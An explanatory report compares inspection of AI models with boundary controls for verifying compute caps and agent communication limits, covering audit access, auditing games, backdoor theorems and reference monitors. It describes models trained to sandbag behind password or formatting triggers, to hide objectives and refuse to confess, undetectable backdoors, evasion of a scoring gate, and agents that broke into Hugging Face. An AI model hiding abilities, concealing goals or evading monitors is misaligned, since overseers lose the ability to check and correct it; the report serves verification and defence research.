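# Verifying Limits on AI Development Without Access to Model Weights: Inspection Compared with Boundary Records

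## What is to be verified, and why access is refused

AI developers are organisations that train AI models. Two of the largest are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. A limit is a rule that binds a developer, whether a government imposed it or the developer promised it. It may cap the computation that goes into one model, or ban certain actions by the developer's AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks step by step with software tools and little human help. The verifier, which may be a regulator, an auditor, a rival company or a foreign state, checks whether the developer keeps the limit. Nearly all the evidence a verifier would want is on the developer's premises.

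A modern AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, the weights, and a program that combines them with whatever a user types in. Training sets the weights by running examples through the model on a cluster of chips, measuring the error, adjusting the weights slightly, and repeating this for weeks or months. Engineers measure the size of a training run by the total number of arithmetic operations it performs, counted in FLOP. Anyone with a copy of the finished weights and the matching program can run the model, or train it further for purposes the developer never intended.

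One way to check a limit is inspection, which means examining the weights, the training records, the code or the model's internal computation. The other way starts from a boundary, a checkpoint that requests must pass before they take effect. Examples include a network gateway that forwards some messages and drops others, and a scheduling program that assigns chips to some jobs and rejects others. The boundary record is the log of what the boundary permitted and blocked. A refusal here means a request that the boundary blocked. When a chatbot declines to answer a question, that is a model refusal, which comes from the weights, and the next round of training can remove it.

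Certification by observed refusals means concluding that a developer is complying with a limit based on what a boundary permits and blocks, without examining the system behind it. The phrase is descriptive, not an established technical term. The underlying ideas come from computer security, auditing and arms control.

### A cluster and two limits

In an illustrative case, a developer has a single cluster of 100,000 chips. Each chip can do 10^15 FLOP per second but averages 40 per cent of that in practice, because it spends much of its time waiting for data and for other chips. Limit A forbids training runs above 10^26 FLOP without a permit. Limit B forbids the developer's agents from sending anything outside the facility except to listed addresses.

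The time the cluster needs to reach limit A follows from two lines of arithmetic:

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^19 FLOP per second

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^19) = 2.5 × 10^6 seconds, or about 29 days

With half the cluster, the same run takes 58 days. Over a year the whole cluster can do about 1.26 × 10^27 FLOP, so a forbidden run needs only 8 per cent of that, and the developer can spend the other eleven months on lawful work.

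Limit A also needs a careful definition of "run". A developer could train a model with 6 × 10^25 FLOP, save the weights, and start a "new" run of the same size from the saved copy. Each run would stay under the cap, but the final model would have been trained with 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. To be usable, limit A must therefore apply to the total compute used to train a given set of weights.

Both limits resemble rules the industry is discussing. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay on 12 September 2026 that called on AI companies to slow development until safety research catches up. In its analysis of the antitrust problems such a slowdown raises, the law firm Holland & Knight lists the amount of training computation among the things companies could agree to restrict. Limit B is a strict, checkable version of a promise in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which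 six technology companies signed the same month. According to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, the signatories will ensure that their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".

### Positive and negative claims

A developer can support a positive claim, such as "We ran this safety test in March", by producing the test, the outputs and the log. The verifier may still suspect a forgery, but has something to examine. The developer has no such evidence to produce for a negative claim like "We ran no training job above 10^26 FLOP", because showing that a hundred jobs were lawful doesn't prove anything about whether it ran another one above the limit.

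Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, says that people who build and deploy AI systems must be able to demonstrate both what they did and what they did not do. The second is harder because a negative claim covers every member of a set. An example is the claim that no training job's total reaches the cap. To establish it, the verifier must check each listed job and also know that the list includes every job. Checking the listed jobs may be laborious, but the developer can cooperate. The verifier cannot tell from the list alone whether the developer left any jobs out.

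Sometimes a verifier can get round this by asking the developer to account for its chip time instead of proving that no forbidden job ran. If the developer can show that lawful work used a little over 92 per cent of the cluster's yearly capacity, the remainder comes to less than 10^26 FLOP, which is too little for a forbidden run from scratch. This still assumes that the developer has no second cluster and that it did not use the unexplained remainder to push a declared run of, say, 9 × 10^25 FLOP over the limit.

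Limit B allows no such margin. If the agents send ten million messages a day and the developer accounts for 99.99 per cent of them, a thousand remain unexplained, and just one message to an unlisted address breaks the limit. A violation of limit B can also be over in a fraction of a second, whereas a violation of limit A takes weeks and occupies a large part of an expensive machine.

### The verifier's two errors

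A verifier can err by accusing a developer who kept the limit (a false accusation, or false positive) or by clearing one who broke it (a missed violation, or false negative).

Suppose the verifier of limit A knows that all 100,000 chips worked on one job for 30 days, but doesn't know their utilisation. At 30 per cent utilisation, the job used 7.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which is under the cap. At 40 per cent it used 1.04 × 10^26, just over the cap, and at 50 per cent it used 1.3 × 10^26. If the verifier treats every such job as a violation, it will accuse some developers who complied but whose software is slow. If it requires certainty before making an accusation, a developer with efficient software can exceed the limit without being accused. Changing the threshold for an accusation reduces one error but increases the other. Reducing both requires better evidence, in this case a measurement of utilisation.

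When violations are rare, even a method with a low error rate can produce mostly false accusations. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 of 1,000 checks concern a real violation, and that a method catches 90 per cent of violations and wrongly accuses 5 per cent of honest developers. It would catch 9 violators and accuse about 50 honest developers, so only about 15 per cent of its accusations would be true. A regulator might accept that rate if an accusation only triggers a closer look, but two rival states bound by a treaty would find it hard to accept.

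The verifier may also report that it cannot tell. This is often the honest answer and avoids both errors, but a developer who controls the evidence can force this outcome whenever it chooses.

### Why developers and states refuse access

Model weights can be copied like any other file. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fits on a drive the size of a wallet. A dishonest inspector could steal in an afternoon what took the developer months of computation to produce. Vetting inspectors does not eliminate the risk, because a hostile intelligence service could do the same after breaking into an honest inspector's laptop.

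Trade secrets are harder to guard than files because a person can remember much of what a rival wants to know. Harack points out that both sides can examine every byte of a piece of checking software and establish that it retains nothing it should not, but nobody can guarantee this about a human inspector. Two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters, in a report The Indian Express published as *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews, a fight*, that Anthropic and OpenAI feared evaluators might take proprietary information to competitors. The precautions under discussion included having company staff watch the evaluators work and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once.

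Another of Reuters' sources said that the information an evaluator needs to judge the risk can be the same information a company regards as crucial intellectual property. Limit A is a clear example. It caps the total computation behind a model, and Anthropic named information about computation and training as commercially sensitive in its announcement on outside evaluators, which Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) summarises.

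States also worry about espionage. Harack writes that they fear other states will exploit vulnerabilities in their industrial or military systems, and a rival power could look for these during an inspection. Privacy is another reason to refuse access, since training records and server logs can contain what customers typed. It may also give a developer good reason to withhold parts of a full boundary record for limit B, which would include the content of messages that agents sent on users' behalf.

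Verifiers also have secrets to protect. Harack's example is a test for knowledge of biological weapons, which may itself contain such knowledge. A developer who sees the test questions in advance can also train a model to pass them while defeating their purpose. Giving everyone access to everything would therefore be unworkable for verifiers as well as developers.

Fist, Khan and colleagues argue in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that these reasons justify less secrecy than companies claim. They note that OpenAI published details of GPT-3's architecture, training recipe and data as recently as 2020, and that leading companies in the United States and China probably already know most of the industry-level technical measures. Their argument is persuasive for general trends and for how a company manages risk. They make an exception for recent breakthroughs, and they do not ask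 anyone to hand over weights. The bigger problem for a verifier is that an honest developer and a cheating one can give identical reasons for refusing access, so a refusal reveals very little about whether the developer keeps its limits.

### What outsiders can obtain in late 2026

According to Harack, developers in April 2026 generally gave evaluators only "black box" access. Evaluators could ask a model questions and read its replies, but could not see its training data, algorithms or weights. The leading American companies have since allowed somewhat more access, nearly all of it voluntarily.

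The European Commission has the strongest legal right of access. Under Article 91 of the EU's AI Act, it can demand documents and information from providers of general-purpose models. Article 92 lets it evaluate a model, directly or through appointed experts, if the documents do not settle whether the provider complies or if it is investigating systemic risks. For that purpose it can request access through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code. The Commission's enforcement powers over these models begin on 2 August 2026, and a provider that withholds access risks a fine. Article 92 does not mention weights, but its wording about technical means is broad enough for the Commission to argue that they are covered. With access through an interface alone, the Commission could only query the model from outside, as earlier evaluators did.

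American law mostly requires documents from AI developers. Fist and colleagues observe that companies have no duty to disclose most of the information about how far they have automated their own AI research. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill of July 2026, would require documents that developers write about themselves: a published safety framework, periodic confidential reports to the Department of Commerce on catastrophic risks from internal use, and notice of critical safety incidents within 72 hours.

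Illinois SB 315 includes a requirement for outside audits. How much access an auditor needs depends on the question the audit has to answer. An auditor who compares a company's conduct with its own safety documents may never need to examine the weights. California's AB 1405, as introduced in 2025, would require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and follow rules of conduct. California's SB 813, from the same year, would have the state recognise private bodies that certify models, and would give participating developers some protection in court. Both bills mainly address who may audit, and leave the auditor and the developer to settle much of the question of access.

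Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have signed the White House Accord, which is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The companies agreed to run internal controls, have an internal team check them, work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and have a board committee oversee all of this. The outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended. This assessment could cover a boundary of the kind limit B needs. The Accord grants no right to weights or training records. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it neither establishes a common auditor nor specifies a single testing method, so each company can satisfy it in its own way.

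Embedded evaluators come much closer to inspection. These are outside researchers who work inside a company for an extended period, like the bank supervisors who keep offices in large banks. Amodei proposed them in his September essay and committed Anthropic to the idea. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised within days to do the same. OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face in July, and both companies were under pressure to show that outsiders were monitoring them.

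Anthropic acted first, announcing on 15 October that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had company computers, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk-assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes. It can require redactions in narrow categories, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks they were justified. METR has no access to customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture. Anthropic's own criteria for good evaluation call for access to how models were trained, so the arrangement does reach training. The lack of access to the architecture matters because the architecture specifies how the weights fit together. Without it, an evaluator can hardly examine the weights independently and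 has to work through the company's tools.

METR is the only organization at this level. The biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers, does narrow reviews and needs approval to publish. Faculty, an AI company owned by the consultancy Accenture, is another early partner. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic will pay for Faculty's work directly and already runs a joint business group with Accenture, the sort of tie that a group of evaluators had asked the industry to rule out.

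OpenAI followed on 16 November, reaching an agreement with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. On paper, its terms allow deeper access. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as saying that assessors receive, according to need, "model checkpoints, source code, training and evaluation data", along with monitoring systems and conversations with researchers. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at some point during training. Access to one can take different forms, however. METR may sample from checkpoints, which means running them and reading the output. Goodfire will analyse the internals of models, but mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers.

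Altman had promised "employee-like access", but critics said the arrangement fell short of that. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo's people may speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

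For verifying limits, the scope of the four assessments matters more than the Slack channels. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi complains that none of the assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, and the published terms support his complaint. METR's first assessment covers one training run, OpenAI's largest so far using reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. METR may learn a great deal about that run, but it will not learn whether OpenAI conducted another one elsewhere, which it would need to know to verify limit A.

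Apollo has undertaken to check the negative claim that OpenAI's models "have not attempted subversion" during internal use. It has six people and four months for the work, and it depends on OpenAI for the records of that use. METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, had earlier faced the same difficulty when they investigated the Hugging Face break-in. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI but needed six, over three visits. They received the more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had noticed gaps in the data themselves.

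## What inspection of weights and training can show

Each kind of access lets a verifier test different claims, so whether the access that OpenAI and Anthropic granted in late 2026 is enough depends on the limit being verified.

The usual scale of access comes from *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024), which took the scale's first three terms from software testing. With black-box access, the auditor can only query the model, which is enough to run a set of test questions or to try by hand to elicit forbidden behaviour. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probability the model assigns to each possible next word, or some of its activations (the intermediate numbers it computes while producing an answer). White-box access gives the auditor the weights, all the activations and the gradients, which measure how a small change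 in any input or weight would alter the output. It also lets the auditor train the model further.

Casper and colleagues propose "de facto" white-box access to address developers' fear that their weights will be stolen. Auditors would run all of these procedures through an interface on the developer's servers but could not copy the weights. Such an interface is hard to design because some harmless-looking outputs, such as weights multiplied by activations, may be enough to reconstruct the weights.

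Their last category, outside-the-box access, covers everything around the model: training data, code, records of the training process, internal test results and documents about decisions. It also includes help from the developer's staff.

Checking Limit A, the cap of 10^26 FLOP, depends almost entirely on this last category. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six FLOP per weight for each token (a word or part of a word) in the training data, if the model uses all its weights on every token. A model with a trillion weights reaches the cap after about 17 trillion tokens. Training it on 10 trillion tokens would use 6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is within the limit, while 20 trillion would use 1.2 × 10^26 and break it. Both runs would produce a two-terabyte file, so inspectors need the number of tokens from the training logs to tell them apart.

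Weights give only indirect evidence about compliance with limit B. A verifier who tests an agent can learn how readily it would send a message to an unlisted address in situations like those in the test, but not whether one of yesterday's ten million messages went to such an address. Weights are much better evidence about compliance with limits on the model itself, such as a ban on having a certain dangerous skill or serving a hidden purpose. Most research on inspection deals with such limits.

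### The argument for deep access

Casper and colleagues note that querying a model can reveal a fault but cannot rule one out. If a model's vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, there are 10^5000 possible prompts of 1,000 tokens, and an auditor can try only a tiny fraction of them. The auditor has to guess which prompts matter, and a developer who learns the guesses in advance can train the model to pass.

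Gradients make searching for faults far more efficient because they show which input changes are most likely to make the model fail. Casper and colleagues note that researchers found several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by using white-box methods on openly available models, then trying the attacks on the closed ones. Further training is another way to find faults. A developer may have trained a model to withhold a dangerous skill without removing it, and training on a small number of new examples can bring the skill back.

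Deep access can also provide evidence that a fault is absent. For example, an auditor may want to know whether a model flatters users by adapting its answers to their politics. With queries alone, the auditor can collect conversations in which this doesn't happen. With access to activations, the auditor can train a classifier to tell from them whether a user has claimed to be conservative or liberal. If the classifier can't, the model probably doesn't encode the information it would need to flatter users in this way. This is stronger evidence than a collection of conversations without flattery, although another classifier might succeed.

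The mathbabe blog post *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), by someone whose company does query-based audits, dismissed the paper as academics writing about work that mostly happens outside academia. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the necessary minimum, and points out that queries work on any type of model and show what the system does in practice, whereas a finding about activations still needs interpretation. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, side with Casper and colleagues and compare black-box testing to doing biology without a microscope.

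### Auditing games

Researchers have since tested these claims with auditing games, in which one group plants a behaviour in a model and another tries to find it without knowing what it is. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit flaws in how its answers were scored and to conceal that it did so. Three of the four teams that investigated the model, with different access, found the hidden objective. The result was encouraging for auditors, but it concerned a single model that the teams knew was worth investigating.

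The UK AI Security Institute ran a harder game, which Taylor, Black and colleagues describe in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025). Sandbagging means hiding an ability during a test. A model that sandbags on tests of dangerous skills could reach the public with weaker safeguards than it needs. In the game, a red team of three or four people prepared five models, and a blue team of similar size had to identify which were sandbagging and on which tests.

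Two of the five models performed below their real ability. The red team had trained one, called Cedar, to imitate a much smaller model unless a secret password came before the prompt. The other, Oak, underperformed only on hacking exercises, and only when the list of available tools had its usual four-space indentation. Indenting the list by two spaces restored its full ability. The remaining three models performed at their full ability, but the red team had made them look suspicious. One used double negatives, and another switched between Greek, Chinese and Arabic while reasoning. The last was a small model padded with layers that did nothing, so it seemed to perform badly for its size.

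In the first phase, the blue team had the weights and 160 person-hours but was not allowed to train the models. It read transcripts, tried prompts and used probes, simple classifiers that look for signs of deception in a model's activations. It classified one of the five models correctly, when coin tosses would have averaged two and a half. It put the chance of sandbagging above 90 per cent for each of the three honest models, and wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". The probes detected one of the sandbagging models, but they also reacted to the double negatives, and the blue team did not trust them enough to rely on them.

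In the second phase, the blue team had 80 more person-hours and permission to train the models. Training Cedar on a single correct answer sharply raised its scores, and the team raised its estimate of the probability that Cedar was sandbagging from 25 to 96 per cent. It also withdrew its accusation against the model that switched languages. But it ran out of time to train any model on the hacking exercises and dropped its correct suspicion of Oak, so it finished with two right out of five. Later analysis suggested that the same technique would probably have caught Oak and cleared the padded model. But some false accusations would have been hard to avoid, because training also raised the scores of honest models.

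Taylor and colleagues caution that models trained directly to sandbag may be harder to detect than models that learn to do so by accident. This makes the game more realistic for a verifier, who must allow for developers who cheat deliberately. The game was too easy in another respect, because its rules forbade the red team from training its models to defeat white-box detectors, which a cheating developer would have no reason to avoid. One blue team and ten models, counting a practice round, are too few to give an error rate, but the game does show that a competent team with the weights can wrongly flag every honest model and fail to detect a model that is sandbagging.

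Games with human players are slow, and players cannot repeat a game once they know the answer. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore replaced the blue team with an AI agent in *AuditBench*. They chose 14 behaviours, including a hidden preference for Russia's geopolitical interests and a bias against AI regulation, and planted each in four ways to produce 56 models. They also trained the models not to confess. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and ended each attempt with ten guesses about the planted behaviour. An attempt succeeded if any guess was right.

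With an ordinary chat interface, the agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of attempts. It did best, at 58 per cent, with a tool that had a second AI model write many varied openings and made the target continue them as plain text, outside the chat format. This tool needs no access to weights or activations. The white-box tools did worse. On the models easiest to audit, they raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. On models with the stronger training against confession, the agent did slightly worse with white-box tools than without them. For the hardest group, no tool improved on the ordinary chat interface by more than 2.1 percentage points.

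One problem was that the agent could not use what the tools found. One model cheated on programming problems by writing the expected test answers into its code. A white-box tool correctly identified activations related to competitive programming, but the agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code.

These results weaken the argument for deep access less than they first seem to. AuditBench's white-box tools read or adjust activations, but none trains the model, and training was the technique that worked best in the British game. An auditor with the weights can also use every black-box tool. All 56 models contained a hidden behavior, so the benchmark measures missed violations but not false accusations, which were the blue team's biggest problem.

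The success of black-box methods also depends on how much the model discloses. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), an AI auditor investigated clinical models with planted biases. Its black-box success correlated strongly (0.79) with how often a model stated its own bias. A developer who wants to hide a behaviour can train the model not to mention it. The stronger training against confession in AuditBench did this, and the models became harder to audit.

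### Four levels of assurance

Auditing games test a model, but a verifier usually needs to know about the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of whole companies. Each level specifies the access auditors need and what they must still take on trust.

| Level | Typical access | What auditors assume | What they can detect |
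|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks of queries to several versions of a model, plus a few internal documents | The company's statements are largely true | Dangerous skills that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policy and documents |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months of grey-box access, samples of training logs, records of chip allocation, staff interviews | The samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving them | Negligence; gaps between policy and practice; selective reporting of test results |
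| AAL-3, high | Years of white-box access to all models, training data, detailed compute accounts, authority to examine anything | The monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Most concealment, including undisclosed major training runs |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous access to all infrastructure, tamper-evident logs, short-notice visits | Nobody has a wholly new evasion technique or has broken well-studied cryptography | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden runs |

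A verifier of limit A would need at least AAL-3. At AAL-2, auditors see only the company's own records of chip allocation, so any run it leaves out remains hidden. AAL-3 adds compute accounting, a full account of the company's chip time, which Brundage and colleagues warn is technically difficult. They say auditors at the lower levels will probably have to take claims about computation on trust.

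They estimate that an AAL-1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and audits at the two highest levels, AAL-3 and AAL-4, several million dollars a year. These audits cost little compared with a cluster of 100,000 chips, so the main obstacles are technology and permission. In January 2026 they judged AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet feasible, and thought AAL-3 might become feasible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if large investments began soon, so the table's entries for those two levels are predictions. METR's arrangement with Anthropic falls short of AAL-3 because METR cannot see the architecture and has no authority to examine whatever it likes.

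The entry for AAL-2 may also be optimistic about how well auditors can investigate sandbagging. Brundage and colleagues expect auditors at that level to do so with the help of model internals, but the British blue team did much the same in its first phase and got one model out of five right.

### Behaviour that inspection cannot find

A skilled and dishonest trainer can do more than the red team did. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that some hidden behaviour cannot be found by any practicable inspection. A backdoor is a secret way to change a model's output by slightly altering its input. In their example, a bank pays an outside firm to train a classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) to approve or reject loans. The firm builds in a backdoor and can then charge applicants to learn which small change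 to the last digits of the requested amount guarantees approval.

One theorem shows that a trainer can add a backdoor to any classifier such that an auditor who can only send queries, and has a realistic amount of computing power, will not find even one input on which the altered and original versions differ. The proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist, an assumption that much of internet security also relies on. The theorem does not guarantee that the backdoor will stay hidden from an auditor who reads the weights.

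A stronger theorem shows that even auditors who have the architecture, the weights and the training data have no efficient way to tell a model with the backdoor from a clean one. The theorem applies to two training methods, random Fourier features and a method for a simple network with a single hidden layer. It assumes that certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. In the proof, the trainer follows the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers that training starts from.

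Today's language models are much deeper than the networks Goldwasser and colleagues studied, and developers train them by other methods. The researchers left open whether similar backdoors are possible with other popular training methods. Their work still gives a verifier reason not to treat a clean inspection as proof that nothing is hidden.

Access to the training process can help where access to the weights does not. If the verifier supplies the random numbers and can check that the developer ran the agreed algorithm correctly, the developer cannot plant this kind of backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues note that proving the training was correct takes considerably more work than the training itself. They also note that the remedy suits a firm that only rents out computing power, and is much harder to apply when the trainer also contributes the expertise and chooses the method, as an AI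 developer does.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

Another limit on inspection comes from the theory of computation. In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice proved that no algorithm can decide, for every possible program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do.

Limit B illustrates the reason. Suppose a checker could tell whether any given program will ever send a message to an unlisted address. For any program P, we can build a new program that runs P, discards any messages P tries to send, and then, if P finishes, sends one message to an unlisted address. The new program breaks limit B if and only if P finishes. The checker could therefore determine whether any program finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that.

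The theorem covers only behaviour. Anyone can still count the instructions in a program or the weights in a model. The theorem also does not affect Limit A, because the amount of computation that went into a model is part of its history rather than its behaviour.

A single fixed model is also easier to check than programs in general. If it accepts inputs up to some maximum length and always stops after a set number of steps, a verifier could in principle try every input. In practice, this would take too much computation, because there are 10^5000 possible prompts of 1,000 tokens alone.

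*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026), a single-author preprint, applies Rice's theorem to systems that rewrite themselves. According to the preprint, even if a verifier has certified such a system as safe today, no algorithm can determine in general whether it will still be safe after its next modification. Rice's theorem applies here because staying safe after a change is also a property of behaviour. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that a lasting certificate is possible only for systems whose behaviour has stopped changing. He argues that supervision by a second AI does not help, because the supervisor would need to be just as general and would raise the same problem.

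The preprint's argument from Rice's theorem is short and sound in outline, but its conclusion that nobody can build a verifiably safe general AI is broader than a verifier's problem. The theorem rules out any single procedure that always gives the right answer for every system and every modification, whereas a verifier has to judge one developer's next update. Software engineers routinely prove useful facts about particular programs, either by writing them in forms that are easy to analyse or by accepting "cannot tell" for the rest. Gumbau Mezquita himself accepts that one fixed system can be verified at one moment.

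The same caution applies to the theorems about backdoors. They show that a trainer can hide some behaviour from every efficient test, but this does not mean that a particular test will miss a particular fault. In the British game, for example, training on one correct answer restored both sandbagging models to full performance.

A verifier's certificate therefore has to expire. Brundage and colleagues reach the same conclusion from the experience of other industries. They want each certificate to specify the model version and safety settings it covers, and to lapse when the developer makes a material change. A developer that updates its models every few weeks would need inspections just as often.

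### Which weights, and which other runs

Inspectors see the weights that the developer gives them. The developer may be running a different version for customers or its own staff, either to deceive the inspectors or because it updated the model after they left. At AAL-2, auditors would compile a statistical signature of the audited model's behaviour and compare it with the model in service. This works only for copies that the auditors can query, which may exclude a version that runs only inside the company. Cryptographic proofs that a given model is the one in use are still being developed.

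The weights also don't list the developer's other training runs. A developer could hand over all its lawful models with genuine data and logs, pass every test, and still hide a month spent on a forbidden model. Only an account of the chips' time would expose that month. At AAL-4, Brundage and colleagues would add unannounced visits and rewards for employees who report computation missing from the accounts.

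## Which limits a boundary can enforce

A network gateway can block a forbidden message regardless of what the model's weights contain, so the backdoors and sandbagging that defeat inspectors matter much less. The verifier must instead establish that every message passes through the gateway and that the limit is of a kind a gateway can enforce. Computer scientists have worked on both problems since the 1970s.

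### The reference monitor

In the early 1970s the United States Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reported a specialist panel's conclusions on how to do this safely. The panel considered the threat of a malicious user with a legitimate account who could write and run any program. It proposed a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what its user may do. For limit B, the list would contain the addresses each agent may send messages to.

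Anderson set three requirements for the monitor. It must always be invoked, which security engineers call complete mediation. For limit B, this means that it must cover every way out of the facility, including the backup line and the maintenance contractor's port. It must be tamper-proof, because a program that can edit the list can give itself any permission. It must also be small enough for people to analyse and test completely, since otherwise nobody can know whether it works in every case. Hiring attackers cannot replace this analysis because, as Anderson wrote, the system's security is unknown if they fail to break in.

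A commercial system of the time, GCOS III on the HIS 635 computer, failed all three requirements. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but the program had to call the operating system for input and output, and most of the operating system ran with the confinement switched off. Treating the operating system itself as the monitor would not have solved the problem, because it had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse completely, and testers had broken into it several times.

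The Air Force was protecting its own computers from some of their users. A verifier is in a harder position, because the developer under suspicion usually builds and runs the boundary. *External Admission Boundary for Pre-Execution AI Action Control* (B., 2026) proposes a test for such cases. The paper is one independent researcher's draft, not an adopted standard, but the test is sensible. Under this test, a boundary is merely a "surrogate" if actions can proceed without outside permission, or if whoever carries them out can also approve them or bypass the check. A real boundary must also block the action when the outside authority fails to answer.

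By this test, a scheduler that the developer alone controls is a surrogate boundary for limit A, even if it signs every decision cryptographically. A scheduler that needs a regulator's signature to start a large job could pass, provided nobody can start such a job without that signature. However, an outage at the regulator would then stop new large jobs from starting.

### Schneider's theorem

Even a perfect reference monitor cannot enforce every rule. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) examines monitors that only watch a system's steps and halt it when the next step would break a rule. It proves that they can enforce only safety properties, a technical term for rules whose every violation shows in a finite sequence of events.

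The definition is easiest to read in the notation of Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*. Let σ be an execution, meaning a finite or endless sequence of actions, and let P(σ) mean that σ obeys the rule. The rule is a safety property if

∀σ: ¬P(σ) ⇒ ∃σ′ ≼ σ: ∀τ ≽ σ′: ¬P(τ)

Here σ′ is finite, σ′ ≼ σ means that σ begins with σ′, and τ ≽ σ′ means that τ begins with σ′. In words, every execution that breaks the rule has some finite beginning whose possible continuations all break the rule too.

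The proof starts from the fact that such a monitor can use only the steps so far to decide whether to halt the system. If it halts the system, those steps become the whole execution, so they must satisfy the rule by themselves. To stop a bad execution, it must halt the system after finitely many steps.

Schneider's example of an enforceable rule is that a program may not send messages after it has read a file. The monitor needs only two states, "no file read yet" and "file read". It switches to the second state when the program reads a file, and from then on it halts the program if it tries to send a message.

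Limit B is simpler still, because one message to an unlisted address is enough to violate it. Limit A is also a safety property. The total computation used to produce a set of weights can only grow, so once it passes 10^26 FLOP the violation is permanent. But the boundary can enforce this limit only by keeping a record of earlier jobs, because a developer could otherwise split a forbidden run into several that each stay under the cap.

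*Agent Control Protocol* (Fernandez, 2026) measured how much this kind of memory matters for agents by sending 500 requests, each acceptable by itself, to two gates that used the same scoring rule. The gate without memory approved all 500. The paper's own protocol, which keeps a history, allowed only two without escalation and was refusing outright after 11 actions. An earlier version counted all of an agent's activity together, so many harmless operations in one place could make it refuse an unrelated request elsewhere. Fernandez also found that an attacker who knew the scoring formula could avoid triggering the gate at all. Limit A doesn't have this last weakness, because a developer who keeps the true total just under the cap is complying.

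A standard example of an unenforceable rule is that everyone who asks for a resource must eventually get it. Suppose a developer promises that its safety team will eventually receive the chips it has requested. If the chips have not arrived after a year, the developer still has not broken its promise, because they might arrive later. The same is true after any length of time, so no finite record can show a violation.

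Adding a deadline turns the promise into a safety property, but a monitor still can't enforce it because, as Schneider points out, a monitor can halt a program but cannot stop time from passing. The FRONTIER Act's 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents has the same problem. Basin, Jugé and colleagues, in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, therefore separate the actions a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe. This distinction is useful for verifiers because a record may prove that a developer missed a deadline even though no boundary could have made the developer act in time.

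The theorem does not cover rules about information flow, for a different reason. Whether a message leaks a secret depends on what the sender would have written if the secret had been different, and a monitor observes only what the sender actually wrote. Limit B can block messages to unlisted addresses, but it does not guarantee that messages to listed addresses contain nothing confidential.

### Stricter rules and stronger monitors

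When a boundary cannot enforce the rule people want, it can often enforce a stricter one. For example, Schneider's ban on sending after reading a file stops a program from leaking what it read, but also blocks every harmless message the program might have sent afterwards.

The same trade-off arises with limit A if the scheduler records chip time but not utilisation. To guarantee that no job exceeds the cap, the scheduler must count every chip as running at full speed. The cluster's 100,000 chips would then do 10^20 FLOP per second and reach the cap in 10^6 seconds, or 11.6 days. A job running at 40 per cent utilisation would have done only 4 × 10^25 FLOP by then, so the scheduler would stop it at 40 per cent of the cap. With a trustworthy measurement of utilisation, the scheduler could let the job continue until day 29.

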